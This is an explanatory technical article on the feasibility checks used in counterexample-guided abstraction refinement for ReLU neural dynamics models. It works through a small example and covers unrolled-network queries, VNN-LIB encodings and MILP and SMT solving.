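# Checking whether abstract counterexample traces are feasible in a neural dynamics model

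## What does it mean for an abstract counterexample trace to be feasible?

A neural dynamics model is a neural network that takes a system's current state, such as the position and speed of a cart, and predicts the state one time step later. Many models also take an action as a second input. Feeding each output back in as the next input produces a run, which is a sequence of states x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, with xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ), where f is the network. The safety question is whether any run that starts in a given set of initial states ever enters a given set of unsafe states.

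Simulation can show that the network reaches an unsafe state, but it can't prove that the network never does. The states are vectors of real numbers, so there are infinitely many starting points, and simulation can test only some of them. Model checking, which proves properties of systems by exhaustive search, groups the states into finitely many cells, treats each cell as a single abstract state, and searches the resulting graph. However, some paths to unsafe cells in this graph may not match any run of the network. The feasibility check distinguishes these paths from the ones that do.

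### Cells, arrows and a small example

A cell is a set of states, here usually a box or a polyhedron. The graph has an arrow from cell A to cell B if f maps at least one state in A into B. In model checking, this rule is called existential abstraction. *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) uses it as the basis for the procedure that most later work follows.

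The graph has an arrow from cell A to cell B if the network can move from even one state in A to a state in B. Every run of the network therefore traces a path in the graph. If no path leads from an initial cell to an unsafe cell, no run does either, and the network is safe. However, a path in the graph need not come from a run.

A network with one input and two neurons is enough to show this. Let

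f(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(4x − 2) on the interval [0, 1],

where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Up to x = 0.5 the second term is zero and f doubles its input. Beyond 0.5 the function comes back down as 2 − 2x. Four cells cover the interval, and the table gives the set of values that f takes on each.

| Cell | States | Values of f on the cell | Arrows to |
|---|---|---|---|
| P0 (initial) | [0, 0.2] | [0, 0.4] | P0, P1 |
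| P1 | [0.2, 0.6] | [0.4, 1] | P1, P2, P3 |
| P2 | [0.6, 0.9] | [0.2, 0.8] | P0, P1, P2 |
| P3 (unsafe) | [0.9, 1] | [0, 0.2] | P0, P1 |

(Neighbouring cells share an endpoint, so the arrows P2→P0 and P3→P1 hang on the single state 0.9, which maps to 0.2. Neither arrow matters in what follows.)

An abstract trace is a path in this graph from an initial cell to an unsafe one, and its horizon k is the number of steps. The only way into P3 is from P1, and P0 has an arrow to P1, so the shortest trace is P0→P1→P3, with horizon 2.

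### Why real steps may not join up

Each arrow in that trace corresponds to a real step of the network. The state 0.15 lies in P0 and maps to 0.3, which lies in P1. The state 0.47 lies in P1 and maps to 0.94, which lies in P3. But 0.3 and 0.47 are different states of P1. A run that reaches 0.3 goes next to 0.6, which is well below the unsafe cell, P3. A run can reach 0.47 only from 0.235 or 0.765, and neither lies in P0. No run from P0 can reach P3 in two steps, because P0 ends at 0.2, so one step reaches at most 0.4 and two steps reach at most 0.8, while P3 begins at 0.9.

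The error arises because merging states into a cell discards the information about which state the run is in. Each state in P1 has exactly one successor, but P1 as a whole has three outgoing arrows, and the search can follow any of them regardless of how it entered P1.

A witness run for a trace C₀→C₁→…→Cₖ is a run of the network that starts in the initial set and has x₀ in C₀, x₁ in C₁, and so on up to xₖ in Cₖ. The trace is feasible if it has a witness run and spurious if it has none. The difference between a trace and a feasible trace comes down to the order of two quantifiers. For a trace, *every step has some state* that makes it possible. For a feasible trace, *some single starting state* makes every step possible. Since f is a function, choosing x₀ fixes the whole run, so the check amounts to asking whether a certain subset of the initial cell is empty. (If the model takes actions,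 a witness run must also specify an action for each step.)

The trace P0→P1→P1→P3, by comparison, spends one more step in P1. The run 0.125→0.25→0.5→1 follows it, so this trace is feasible and the network is unsafe. The starting states that follow the trace, found by working backwards through the three steps, are those from 0.1125 to 0.1375. They make up an eighth of P0, so a handful of random starts would probably include one.

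As the two traces illustrate, showing that P0→P1→P3 is spurious rules out only that path and doesn't establish whether the network is safe.

Two details of the definition matter later. The first is timing. The trace fixes which cell the run occupies at each step, so the run cannot stay in a cell longer than the trace specifies. *Making Abstraction Refinement Efficient in Model Checking* (Tian and Duan, 2010) uses a looser test, which compares each cell only with its neighbours in the trace and lets the run take any number of steps inside a cell before leaving it. On the running example, this test would accept P0→P1→P3 as real, because a run can enter P1 at 0.25, move within it to 0.5 and then leave for P3. That run exists, but its trace is P0→P1→P1→P3. The looser test may be enough for finding some route to danger, but it is the wrong test for a trace with a fixed number of steps.

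In the example, every state of P0, the first cell in the trace, is initial, and every state of P3, the last, is unsafe. With coarser cells, one cell might contain both safe and unsafe states, so a run could reach that cell without reaching an unsafe state. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking* (the 2003 journal version), exclude this by requiring that all states in a cell agree on the properties in the specification. Without that requirement, the witness run has to end in an unsafe state, not just in the right cell.

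### The loop around the check

The check is one step of a loop, counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, or CEGAR:

1. Choose a coarse set of cells and build the graph.
2. Search the graph for a trace from an initial cell to an unsafe one. If there is none, stop: the network is safe.
3. Check the trace. If it has a witness run, stop: the network is unsafe, and the run is the proof.
4. If the trace is spurious, split cells so that the trace disappears, and return to step 2.

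In the 1990s, Robert Kurshan's "localization reduction" started with the few system components closest to the property being checked, and added variables whenever a counterexample turned out to be spurious. Tian and Duan credit him with this framework. Clarke and colleagues turned it into an automatic method for large hardware designs. Their refinements can split a variable's values into a few groups, while Kurshan's method could only keep or drop the whole variable. They tried it on a Fujitsu multimedia processor with about 500 latches, on which two existing model checkers had failed. After three refinements, their tool found a previously unknown bug.

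Their feasibility check is short enough to give in full. Let S₀ be the initial states in the trace's first cell. Then, for each later cell, compute

Sᵢ = f(Sᵢ₋₁) ∩ Cᵢ,

the states of Cᵢ that some state in Sᵢ₋₁ maps to. (Their systems may have several successors for a state. For a network there is one.) Clarke and colleagues prove that the trace has a concrete counterpart exactly when none of these sets is empty. The less obvious half of the proof runs backwards: pick any state in the last set, note that it has a predecessor in the set before, and continue until the chain reaches S₀. The chain, read forwards, is a witness run.

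The sets keep the information that the graph discards. For P0→P1→P3, the first set is S₀ = [0, 0.2]. One step gives [0, 0.4], of which [0.2, 0.4] lies in P1. The next step gives [0.4, 0.8], none of which lies in P3, so the last set is empty. For P0→P1→P1→P3, the sets are [0, 0.2], [0.2, 0.4], [0.4, 0.6] and [0.9, 1], and none is empty.

When the check fails, the sets also show where to refine the abstraction. The last nonempty set on the spurious trace, [0.2, 0.4], contains what Clarke and colleagues call dead-end states: runs following the trace reach them, but none continues to the next cell, P3. The "bad" states, also in P1, lie between 0.45 and 0.55. They map into P3, which is why the abstraction has an arrow from P1 to P3, but no run following the trace reaches them. In Clarke and colleagues' example, which has twelve values in groups of three, 9 is the dead-end state and 7 is the bad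 state with a transition to the last group.

Refinement has to put the dead-end states and the bad states in different cells, and cutting P1 at 0.42 does this. P0 now has arrows only to itself and the lower part of P1, and the lower part has no arrow to P3, so the spurious trace is gone. On the next pass, the shortest trace goes from P0 through the lower and then the upper part of P1 to P3. The check finds the concrete run 0.125→0.25→0.5→1, which proves that the network is unsafe, and the loop stops.

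The cut is easy to choose with one variable, but not in general. Clarke and colleagues prove that finding the coarsest refinement that removes the trace is NP-hard, so they use a heuristic. The loop still always ends on a finite system, because the sets Sᵢ can be computed exactly and a cell of finitely many states can be split only finitely many times.

### Continuous states

A neural dynamics model does not automatically have either of those guarantees. Researchers faced this problem in hybrid systems well before they applied such methods to neural networks. Hybrid systems combine continuous variables with discrete modes, as a thermostat does with a temperature and an on/off switch. In 2003, two groups independently extended CEGAR to hybrid systems.

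Clarke, Fehnker and colleagues, in *Abstraction and Counterexample-Guided Refinement in Model Checking of Hybrid Systems*, call the check "validation" and use the same forward recursion. For most hybrid systems, no algorithm computes the set of successors exactly, so a tool has to work with a larger set that contains it, typically a polyhedron. The larger set may overlap the next cell when the true set does not, and then the check fails to refute a spurious trace. If the loop ends by finding no trace, the system is still guaranteed to be safe, but the matching result for the unsafe verdict assumes exact successor sets. The loop may also never end, since an infinite system may have no finite abstraction that settles whether it is safe.

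The graph has the same limitation, since some arrows may not correspond to any real step if the tool over-approximates when it draws them. A trace can then be spurious because one of its steps is impossible from every state in the cell where it starts. This failure is simpler than the one in the running example, and checking the whole trace covers both.

In *Counter-Example Guided Predicate Abstraction of Hybrid Systems*, by contrast, Alur, Dang and Ivančić over-approximate when searching the graph but under-approximate when following a trace, so the sets they carry forward contain only states that runs really reach. The tool may therefore reject a feasible trace, rather than accept an infeasible one, because an under-approximated set can be empty even when a witness run exists. In their loop this seems tolerable, because it takes extra time but does not produce a false proof of safety. After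 rejecting the trace, the tool splits cells, and the new graph still covers every run, so a later pass can still find the real counterexample.

Even where an adequate approximation exists, computing it takes work. Looking up successors in a discrete system usually takes little computation. In *Refining abstractions of hybrid systems using counterexample fragments*, Fehnker, Clarke and colleagues describe the same operation as fairly computationally demanding for hybrid systems, because it means evaluating and over-approximating the continuous dynamics. They also look for ways to examine only parts of a trace.

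ReLU networks are easier to analyze exactly than most hybrid systems because they are piecewise linear. A ReLU network maps a polyhedron to a finite union of polyhedra, so exact reachable sets can in principle be computed. But the number of polyhedra can multiply with every step, so much of the work on checking feasibility is about avoiding exact sets.

Vinzent, Wu and colleagues also describe this mismatch between steps in *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification*. In the systems they study, a neural network chooses each action, and explicit rules over bounded integers determine what the action does. They call a state that justifies an abstract transition a "transition witness". As in classical model checking, a trace can be spurious because no run that follows it up to some step reaches a suitable witness for the next one. It can also be spurious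 because a run reaches a state where the required step is possible but the network chooses a different action, a cause that classical model checking lacks. In a neural dynamics model, the network is the transition rule, so this second cause does not arise, but every step of the check has to reason about the network.

### Three outcomes and the evidence for each

Every trace is either feasible or spurious, but a check that runs on a real computer for a limited time can also return "unknown". These three outcomes require quite different evidence.

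One witness run is enough to show that a trace is *feasible*. The run can come from a solver, a gradient search or a lucky guess, because anyone can check it by evaluating the network k times and testing that each state lies in the right cell. This check shows that the trace is feasible in the network, but the physical system that the network models may behave differently.

A *spurious* verdict needs an argument that covers every starting state. For P0→P1→P3, x₀ is at most 0.2, so x₁ is at most 0.4 and x₂ is at most 0.8. The unsafe cell begins at 0.9, so the trace is spurious. This argument uses only upper bounds, which is enough because any over-approximation of the reachable states proves a trace spurious if it misses the trace's cell at some step. Failing to find a witness, even after a long search, does not prove that a trace is spurious.

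The outcome is *unknown* when the check has neither a validated witness run nor a proof that none exists. The running example can also produce this outcome. Suppose that, after the first step, a crude check continues from the whole of P1 instead of only the reachable interval [0.2, 0.4]. The values of f on P1 extend to 1, so the check cannot exclude P3 and therefore cannot prove that the trace is spurious. A search for witnesses also fails, because none exist.

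More precise methods fail in the same way on larger networks and longer traces, where the bounds loosen or the solver runs out of time. A loop that treats "unknown" as "spurious" and deletes an arrow may remove the only path that a real unsafe run would follow.

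## How is a trace written as a query on the unrolled network?

A trace is feasible if a single run passes through all of its cells in order, so the query has to describe the whole run at once. Each state on the run gets its own variable, and a copy of the network links each state to the next. For a trace C₀→C₁→…→Cₖ, the query is whether there are states x₀, …, xₖ and inputs u₀, …, uₖ₋₁ that satisfy all of these constraints:

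- x₀ ∈ Init
- xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ) and uᵢ ∈ U, for i = 0, …, k−1
- xᵢ ∈ Cᵢ, for i = 0, …, k
- xₖ ∈ Unsafe

Init and Unsafe are the initial and unsafe sets, and U is the set of inputs the model may receive. A query for a model without inputs needs only the states. Boxes and polyhedra are defined by linear inequalities, so if all these sets have that form, the only nonlinear constraints come from the network. If the unsafe set is a union of several polyhedra, a tool can run one query for each.

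The k copies of f, joined in sequence, form the unrolled network. The copies share weights, but each has its own neuron values because each receives a different state. If the model has n ReLUs, the query therefore contains kn ReLUs.

For the trace P0→P1→P3 in the running example, the constraints are

- 0 ≤ x₀ ≤ 0.2
- x₁ = ReLU(2x₀) − ReLU(4x₀ − 2) and 0.2 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.6
- x₂ = ReLU(2x₁) − ReLU(4x₁ − 2) and 0.9 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1

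The variable x₁ is both the output of the first copy and the input of the second, so the second step must start where the first one ends. The graph of cells does not impose this constraint. If the two copies used separate variables that only had to lie in P1, the steps 0.15→0.3 and 0.47→0.94 would satisfy every constraint, and the spurious trace would pass the check.

The trace P0→P1→P1→P3 has one more copy:

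- 0 ≤ x₀ ≤ 0.2
- x₁ = ReLU(2x₀) − ReLU(4x₀ − 2) and 0.2 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.6
- x₂ = ReLU(2x₁) − ReLU(4x₁ − 2) and 0.2 ≤ x₂ ≤ 0.6
- x₃ = ReLU(2x₂) − ReLU(4x₂ − 2) and 0.9 ≤ x₃ ≤ 1

The values 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 and 1 satisfy all of these, so the answer is "yes" and the solution is itself the witness run.

### Which constraints to keep

A tool can keep only the trace's actions, or only its modes, rather than every cell. A mode is a discrete part of the state, such as a gear or an on/off switch. If the tool keeps only the two ends of the trace, the query becomes bounded model checking, which searches for a violation after a fixed number of steps without using an abstraction.

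| Constraints kept | What a "no" rules out | What a "yes" provides |
|---|---|---|
| Both ends and every cell | Unsafe runs that follow this trace | A witness run for the trace |
| Both ends and the sequence of actions or modes | Every run with this sequence that is unsafe at step k | An unsafe run, possibly through other cells |
| Both ends only | Every run that is unsafe at step k | An unsafe run, possibly with other cells and actions |

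Each row drops constraints from the row above, so a run that solves the full-trace query also solves the other two. If the query that constrains only the two ends of the trace has no solution, the other two have none either.

The answers differ for the trace P0→P0→P1→P3. It is spurious, because x₁ is at most 0.2 and so x₃ is at most 0.8. But if the tool keeps only the constraints on the first and last states, the query at horizon 3 has the solution 0.125→0.25→0.5→1, which is in P1 after one step, where the trace requires P0. The trace is still spurious, but this run proves that the network is unsafe, so a CEGAR loop can stop there.

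At horizon 2, the query that constrains only x₀ and x₂ has no solution, so every two-step trace from P0 to P3 is infeasible. The earlier refutation of P0→P1→P3 already proves this, because it never used the constraint on x₁. When a solver reports which constraints its refutation used, a tool can look for unused ones and rule out more traces than the one being checked.

*OVERT* (Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool of the same name that verifies neural network controllers for systems with known nonlinear equations. Its queries constrain only the two ends of the trace. Each query contains the starting set, the linked steps and the negation of the safety property at the last step. A query with no solution proves the property for that last step only. To prove that a pendulum's angle stays above −0.2167 radians for 25 steps, the tool therefore extends the horizon one step at a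 time and solves a query at each length.

Dropping the cells lets a "no" rule out more traces but usually makes it harder to prove. A cell limits the states that enter the next copy of the network, and without that limit more ReLUs can switch between active and inactive. Free actions make the proof harder still, because m possible actions give mᵏ sequences over k steps, and a "no" has to cover all of them. The full-trace query has the most constraints, so it leaves the solver the smallest space to exclude. But the loop may then have to refute many similar traces separately when a broader query would have excluded them together.

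### When the check is a single linear program

The inputs of a ReLU network divide into regions on which no ReLU switches between zero and positive output. On each region, f(x) = Ax + b with A and b fixed. If a cell lies inside one region, the copy of the network whose input is in that cell reduces to this equation.

In the example, only the second ReLU switches, at x = 0.5. P0 lies below that point, and P2 and P3 lie above it, but P1 has states on both sides. For P0→P1→P3, the first copy therefore reduces to x₁ = 2x₀, while the second copy contains an unstable neuron and leaves two cases:

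- If x₁ ≤ 0.5, then x₂ = 2x₁ = 4x₀, which is at most 0.8 and contradicts x₂ ≥ 0.9.
- If x₁ ≥ 0.5, this contradicts x₁ = 2x₀ ≤ 0.4.

Each case is a linear program (a system of linear equations and inequalities), which solvers can decide efficiently even when it is large. The difficulty is the number of cases, which can reach 2ᵐ for m unstable neurons.

Cutting P1 at 0.5 puts each cell of the example inside a single linear region, so any trace can be checked with one linear program. For the trace from P0 through [0.2, 0.5] to P3, the equations are x₁ = 2x₀ and x₂ = 2x₁, and the bounds on x₀ and x₂ contradict each other as before. The last cell of a trace does not need to lie inside a single linear region, because no copy of the network takes a state in it as input.

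This cut makes the check easier but doesn't remove the spurious trace from the graph, because the states from 0.45 to 0.5 still map into P3. The previous section's cut at 0.42 removes the trace but leaves the switching point inside the upper part of P1. A tool that chooses cuts only to remove spurious traces may do little to make the check easier, and vice versa.

Even with the original cells, a tool can often determine whether more ReLUs are active or inactive by combining each cell with the range of outputs from the previous copy. P1 extends to 0.6, but the first copy's output is at most 0.4, so x₁ lies in [0.2, 0.4] and the second copy is linear. On the longer trace, x₂ lies in [0.4, 0.6], which still contains 0.5, so two linear programs remain. Both have solutions, with x₀ from 0.1125 to 0.125 in one and from 0.125 to 0.1375 in the other.

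For a model with inputs, the regions divide the joint space of states and inputs, so even a narrow cell may span several regions if the input can vary widely. Larger networks also tend to have many more regions, and a grid fine enough to fit inside them soon becomes too big to build. The single-program case is therefore rare in practice, but each ReLU that a cell fixes still leaves the solver one fewer to split on.

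### An early version from planning

Planning researchers had already unrolled learned dynamics into one system of constraints, for a different purpose. In 2017, Say, Wu and colleagues trained ReLU networks to predict how reservoirs, heated buildings and a navigating agent change from one time step to the next (*Nonlinear Hybrid Planning with Deep Net Learned Transition Models*). They compiled one copy of the network per step into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. A 0/1 variable records whether each ReLU is active at each step, and constraints set the state at time t+1 equal to the network's output at time t. Their planning horizons ran from 8 to 20 steps.

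The planner's program is similar to the feasibility query, but it starts from one known state instead of a set, and its actions are free variables. At every step it imposes preconditions, such as releasing no more water than a reservoir holds, which constrain the program as the cells of a trace constrain the query. The extended version in *Scalable Planning with Deep Neural Network Learned Transition Models* (Wu, Say and Sanner, 2019) also requires the final state to satisfy goal constraints, just as a feasibility check requires it to lie in the unsafe set. The planner maximizes total reward, whereas a feasibility check only needs to find a solution or prove that none exists.

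Say and colleagues also tried setting the smallest 15% of the weights to zero, because very small coefficients can cause trouble for MILP solvers. On the reservoir problems, plans from the pruned network earned on average 8% more reward than a rule-based planner, compared with 15% for the full network. That loss is acceptable in planning, but in a feasibility check, pruning replaces f with a different function. It's easy to test whether a run of the pruned network is also a run of f, but finding that a trace is infeasible in the pruned network proves nothing about f unless someone bounds the difference between them.

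ReLU networks suit continuous states. For discrete states, *Compact and Efficient Encodings for Planning in Factored State and Action Spaces* (2018) uses binarized neural networks as the learned transition model.

### Preparing the model for unrolling

The output of one copy has to be a valid input for the next, and trained models often don't meet this condition as they stand. Many expect standardised inputs, with the mean subtracted and the result divided by the standard deviation. Wu and colleagues fold this step into the network after training. If input i has mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, and wᵢⱼ is the weight from that input to neuron j, the new weight and bias are

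ŵᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ / σᵢ and b̂ⱼ = bⱼ − Σᵢ μᵢwᵢⱼ / σᵢ.

For example, with mean 2, standard deviation 0.5 and weight 3, the term 3(x − 2)/0.5 becomes 6x − 12. If the model's outputs are also in standardised units, the last layer needs the opposite conversion. Batch normalisation can be folded into the weights and biases in the same way after training, because its means and variances are then constants, but layer normalisation can't, because it computes them from each input.

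Other models predict the change in state instead of the next state. The constraint is then xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + g(xᵢ, uᵢ), where g is the network. The addition is linear, so it adds no ReLUs, but a network file needs a skip connection that carries xᵢ past g and adds it to g's output.

### Inputs, policies and observations

If nothing determines the inputs, they stay in the query as free variables, with a new set for each step. A "yes" means that some sequence of inputs drives the system along the trace. For disturbances such as wind, this is the usual worst-case reading. For actions, it means that a controller could steer the system into the unsafe set, though a particular controller may not. If the arrows of the graph are labeled with actions, the query fixes each uᵢ to the action on its arrow.

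To check a particular controller, the query needs the constraint uᵢ = c(xᵢ), where c is the policy. Sidrane and colleagues write the combined step as h(x) = f(x, c(x)). Both f and c have to receive the same state variable. For example, if x lies in [−1, 1], the policy is c(x) = −x and the next state is x + u, then the true next state is always 0. A tool that first computes the policy's range, [−1, 1], and then lets u vary within it independently of x will compute a range of [−2, 2] for the next state.

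In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) verify systems whose controller receives a camera image instead of the state. No formula describes all the images a camera could produce at a given position, so they follow earlier work and replace the camera with a generator network. The generator turns the state and a few latent variables, which represent conditions such as weather, into an image. Each step is then a longer composition of generator, controller and dynamics, and a query over several steps repeats all three. The latent variables are extra inputs at every step, two for the taxiing aircraft and four for the braking car.

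In the aircraft example, the earlier method computed a range of steering commands for each cell and then combined it with the range of states. From one cell, it found 18 possible successor cells. Cai and colleagues composed the parts, kept the dependence between state and command, and found 13. They also switched to an exact analysis of the network, so composition may explain only part of the difference.

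Each step has its own latent variables, so the query also allows runs in which the weather changes completely from one step to the next. If a condition should stay constant, sharing one variable across all steps would exclude such runs. Either way, the result applies only to images the generator can produce, and Cai and colleagues note that it doesn't guarantee safety with a real camera.

### Hidden state

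A recurrent network carries a memory, called its hidden state, from one step to the next. In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) verify recurrent controllers and define a path as a sequence of pairs (xᵢ, hᵢ), where hᵢ is the hidden state. A query on a recurrent dynamics model can use the same pairs, with the constraint (xᵢ₊₁, hᵢ₊₁) = f(xᵢ, hᵢ, uᵢ). The query must also either fix h₀, often to the zero vector, or restrict it to an initial set.

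The cells will usually constrain only x, so two runs can be in the same physical state and still continue differently because their hidden states differ. If a tool doesn't link successive hidden states and lets each hᵢ take any value, the query admits all the true runs and some false ones. An infeasible result is then still valid, but a feasible one needs a further check. An explicitly unrolled recurrent network also grows quickly with the horizon, which is why Hosseini and colleagues build on a direct MILP encoding instead.

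### Tools that accept only input and output constraints

Many verifiers can't express a constraint on a quantity inside the network. The first version of VNN-LIB, the standard format for verification queries, had this restriction. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) explains that version 1.0 assumes one network with one input and one output. If the unrolled network outputs only xₖ, a query in that format can't require the intermediate states to lie in the trace's cells.

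The unrolled network should output every state after x₀, so the query can constrain each one. For P0→P1→P3, the network is F(x₀) = (f(x₀), f(f(x₀))), and the query constrains the input to [0, 0.2], the first output to [0.2, 0.6] and the second to [0.9, 1]. If the model has actions, F also takes u₀, …, uₖ₋₁ as inputs. Some tools accept only a plain chain of layers, with no skip connections. For these tools, an intermediate value x with a known lower bound ℓ can pass through later layers as ReLU(x − ℓ) + ℓ, which equals x and adds only ReLUs that are always active.

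The merged query has the same solutions, but the cells may help the tool less. A verifier that computes bounds forward from the inputs may test the cell constraints only at the end. On the longer trace, it would then pass x₂ in [0, 0.8] to the third copy, although the cell P1 limits x₂ to [0.2, 0.6]. Roy and colleagues also object that merging prevents solvers from sharing bounds across copies of the same network, and that the tool no longer verifies the file that people deploy.

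Version 2.0 of the format can declare several applications of one network, and it can also name hidden layers. Leaving out the line that gives the version, the query for P0→P1→P3 could look like this:

```
(declare-network f1
  (declare-input  X0 float64 [1])
  (declare-output Y1 float64 [1]))
(declare-network f2 (equal-to f1)
  (declare-input  X1 float64 [1])
  (declare-output Y2 float64 [1]))
(assert (and (>= X0[0] 0.0) (<= X0[0] 0.2)))
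(assert (== X1[0] Y1[0]))
(assert (and (>= X1[0] 0.2) (<= X1[0] 0.6)))
(assert (and (>= Y2[0] 0.9) (<= Y2[0] 1.0)))
```

The `equal-to` line declares that both copies are the same network, and the second assertion joins them. Some solvers may not accept such a query. Daggitt (2025) announced the new version in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* in December 2025, along with definitions of subsets that different verifiers may support, and offered help with upgrading existing solvers. The merged network is safer until a solver supports several linked networks.

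### Parts that the solver cannot represent

Linear and piecewise-linear constraints don't cover everything that a step may contain. A model may use tanh activations, take the sine of an angle as an input, or include a known physical equation alongside the learned part. Sidrane and colleagues handle such functions by enclosing them between two piecewise-linear ones. In place of v = sin(x), the query contains

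L(x) ≤ v ≤ H(x),

where L and H lie below and above the sine on the whole interval that x can occupy. To treat a longer expression, such as sin(x² + y − log z), they first give each intermediate result its own variable, so that every nonlinear function has only one argument. They convert products into sums with logarithms and exponentials, after shifting the variables to make them positive.

Every true run satisfies the new constraints, since the true value of the sine always lies between the bounds. A "no" from the solver therefore proves that the trace is infeasible, but a "yes" doesn't prove that it is feasible, because the solver may have picked a value of v between the bounds that isn't the true sine.

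If x lies in [0, 1] and the unsafe set is v ≥ 0.9, the sine stays outside the unsafe set because its maximum is about 0.841. But if H is the tangent at the midpoint, it reaches about 0.918 at x = 1, so the solver can return a false solution there. With one tangent for each half of the interval, the upper bound reaches only about 0.865, and the answer becomes "no". More segments tighten the bounds but give the solver more cases to check. In their experiments, Sidrane and colleagues used enough segments to keep the maximum relative error below 2%.

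A tool can test a provisional "yes" by running the true functions from the solver's x₀ and inputs. If that run follows the trace into the unsafe set, the trace is feasible. If it doesn't, another run still might, so the tool has to tighten the bounds and try again, or return "unknown".

The bounds also require a finite interval for x at every step. Sidrane and colleagues obtain these intervals by computing a reachable set one step at a time. A trace provides them for the state variables, because xᵢ must lie in Cᵢ, but it does not directly limit quantities computed inside a step. Cai and colleagues ran into this problem with the taxiing aircraft, whose equations contain the tangent of the steering angle. When they added the dynamics to the network as a final layer, the verifier's initial range for that angle extended past 90 degrees, where the tangent is unbounded. Although the verifier supports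 the tangent function, it returned infinite bounds and the attempt failed.

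## How do MILP and SMT solvers decide the query?

Solving a separate linear program for every combination of ReLU cases soon becomes impossible. One step of the pendulum system described later in this section has 246 ReLUs with two cases each, so it could require 2²⁴⁶ linear programs. Solvers for mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) and satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) avoid most of this work by ruling out many combinations at once.

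### One binary variable for each ReLU

A MILP, as in the planning work described earlier, is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers.

Suppose that the input z of a ReLU lies between known bounds l < 0 and u > 0. A variable a, which can only be 0 or 1, and four inequalities then reproduce y = ReLU(z):

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u·a
- y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

If a = 1, the last inequality becomes y ≤ z. Together with y ≥ z, this gives y = z, and y ≥ 0 then requires z ≥ 0. If a = 0, the third inequality becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0, and y ≥ z then requires z ≤ 0. A ReLU whose bounds don't straddle zero needs no binary variable, because the same equation, either y = z or y = 0, holds for every z within the bounds.

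In *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, Lomuscio and Maganti (2017) gave an early version of this encoding that used one large constant M in place of both u and −l. They proved that the resulting program has a solution exactly when some allowed input leads to an output in the target set. In *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues (2018) extended the result to n steps by joining n copies of the constraints.

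The proof depends on M being large enough. If M is smaller than a value that z takes, the constraints exclude true runs, and the solver may report that a feasible trace is spurious. A very large M avoids this error but slows the search.

### Branch and bound

A MILP solver uses branch and bound. It first lets each a take any value from 0 to 1, which turns the program into a linear program. This relaxation keeps every true run but may also admit false ones. If it has no solution, the trace is spurious. If the solver finds a solution in which every a is 0 or 1, that solution is a witness run. Otherwise, the solver picks an a with a fractional value and creates two subproblems, one with a = 0 and one with a = 1. It treats each in the same way and discards any whose relaxation has no solution.

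For the trace P0→P1→P3, the search stops at the first linear program. Let y₁ and y₂ be the outputs of the subtracted ReLU in the two copies of f. States are never negative, so x₁ = 2x₀ − y₁ and x₂ = 2x₁ − y₂. Since y₁ and y₂ are never negative either,

x₂ ≤ 2x₁ ≤ 4x₀ ≤ 0.8,

which contradicts x₂ ≥ 0.9. The argument uses only y ≥ 0 for each subtracted ReLU, and the relaxation keeps that inequality. The solver therefore doesn't have to fix any binary variable.

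The trace P0→P1→P1→P1→P3 can take more work. It is spurious, because a run that follows it has x₂ in [0.4, 0.6] and so x₃ in [0.8, 1], outside P1. Suppose that the tool takes its bounds only from the fact that every state lies in [0, 1]. The input of the subtracted ReLU, 4x − 2, then has bounds −2 and 2 in each copy, and the relaxation admits the false run

0.125 → 0.25 → 0.5 → 0.5 → 1.

The third step is wrong, since f(0.5) = 1. The relaxation allows it by setting the subtracted ReLU's output to 0.5 instead of 0, with a fractional value of a. Writing a₂ and a₃ for the binary variables of the second and third copies, the solver can proceed as follows:

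- With a₃ = 1, x₃ = 2 − 2x₂. Since x₃ is at most 0.6, x₂ must be at least 0.7, which is outside P1.
- With a₃ = 0, x₃ = 2x₂, so x₂ is at most 0.3. The relaxation still has a false solution, 0.125→0.25→0.25→0.5→1, so the solver splits again:
  - With a₂ = 1, x₁ must be at least 0.5, but x₁ ≤ 2x₀ ≤ 0.4.
  - With a₂ = 0, x₂ = 2x₁, which is at least 0.4 and contradicts x₂ ≤ 0.3.

This takes five linear programs, while the four unstable ReLUs have sixteen combinations of cases.

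Tighter bounds make even these splits unnecessary. Eliminating a from the last two of the four inequalities gives

y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

so the relaxation confines (z, y) to a triangle. At z = 0, where the true output is 0, it allows any y up to −ul/(u − l). With bounds of −2 and 2 this error can reach 1, and with M = 100 it can reach 50.

If the tool takes the bounds from cell P1 instead, 4x − 2 lies between −1.2 and 0.4, and the largest error is 0.3. The inequality becomes y ≤ x − 0.2, so each step from P1 must increase the state by at least 0.2. Since x₁ is at least 0.2, x₂ is at least 0.4 and x₃ is at least 0.6. P1 ends at 0.6, so x₃ is exactly 0.6, and x₄ is at most 2 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.8. The first relaxation therefore has no solution.

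### Splitting only when needed

SMT solvers decide logical formulas whose basic statements come from a mathematical theory, such as linear arithmetic. For a general SMT solver such as Z3, a ReLU with input z and output y can be written as a choice between two cases, either z ≥ 0 and y = z, or z ≤ 0 and y = 0. One part of the solver chooses a case for each ReLU, and another checks whether the resulting linear constraints are consistent. If they are not, the solver records a clause that forbids the conflicting choices and tries again.

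This method works for any formula of this kind, but it doesn't use the constraints that hold on both sides, such as y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z. The solver may also have to choose a side for every ReLU before it can answer "yes".

Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues introduced in 2017, postpones these choices. It extends simplex, a standard algorithm for linear programs, and works roughly as follows:

1. Treat the input z and output y of each ReLU as separate variables, and use simplex to find values that satisfy all the linear constraints.
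2. Look for a ReLU whose values violate y = ReLU(z). If there is none, the values form a solution.
3. Otherwise, change z or y so that the two agree, restore the linear constraints, and return to step 2.
4. Split a ReLU into its two cases only if it has needed repair too many times.

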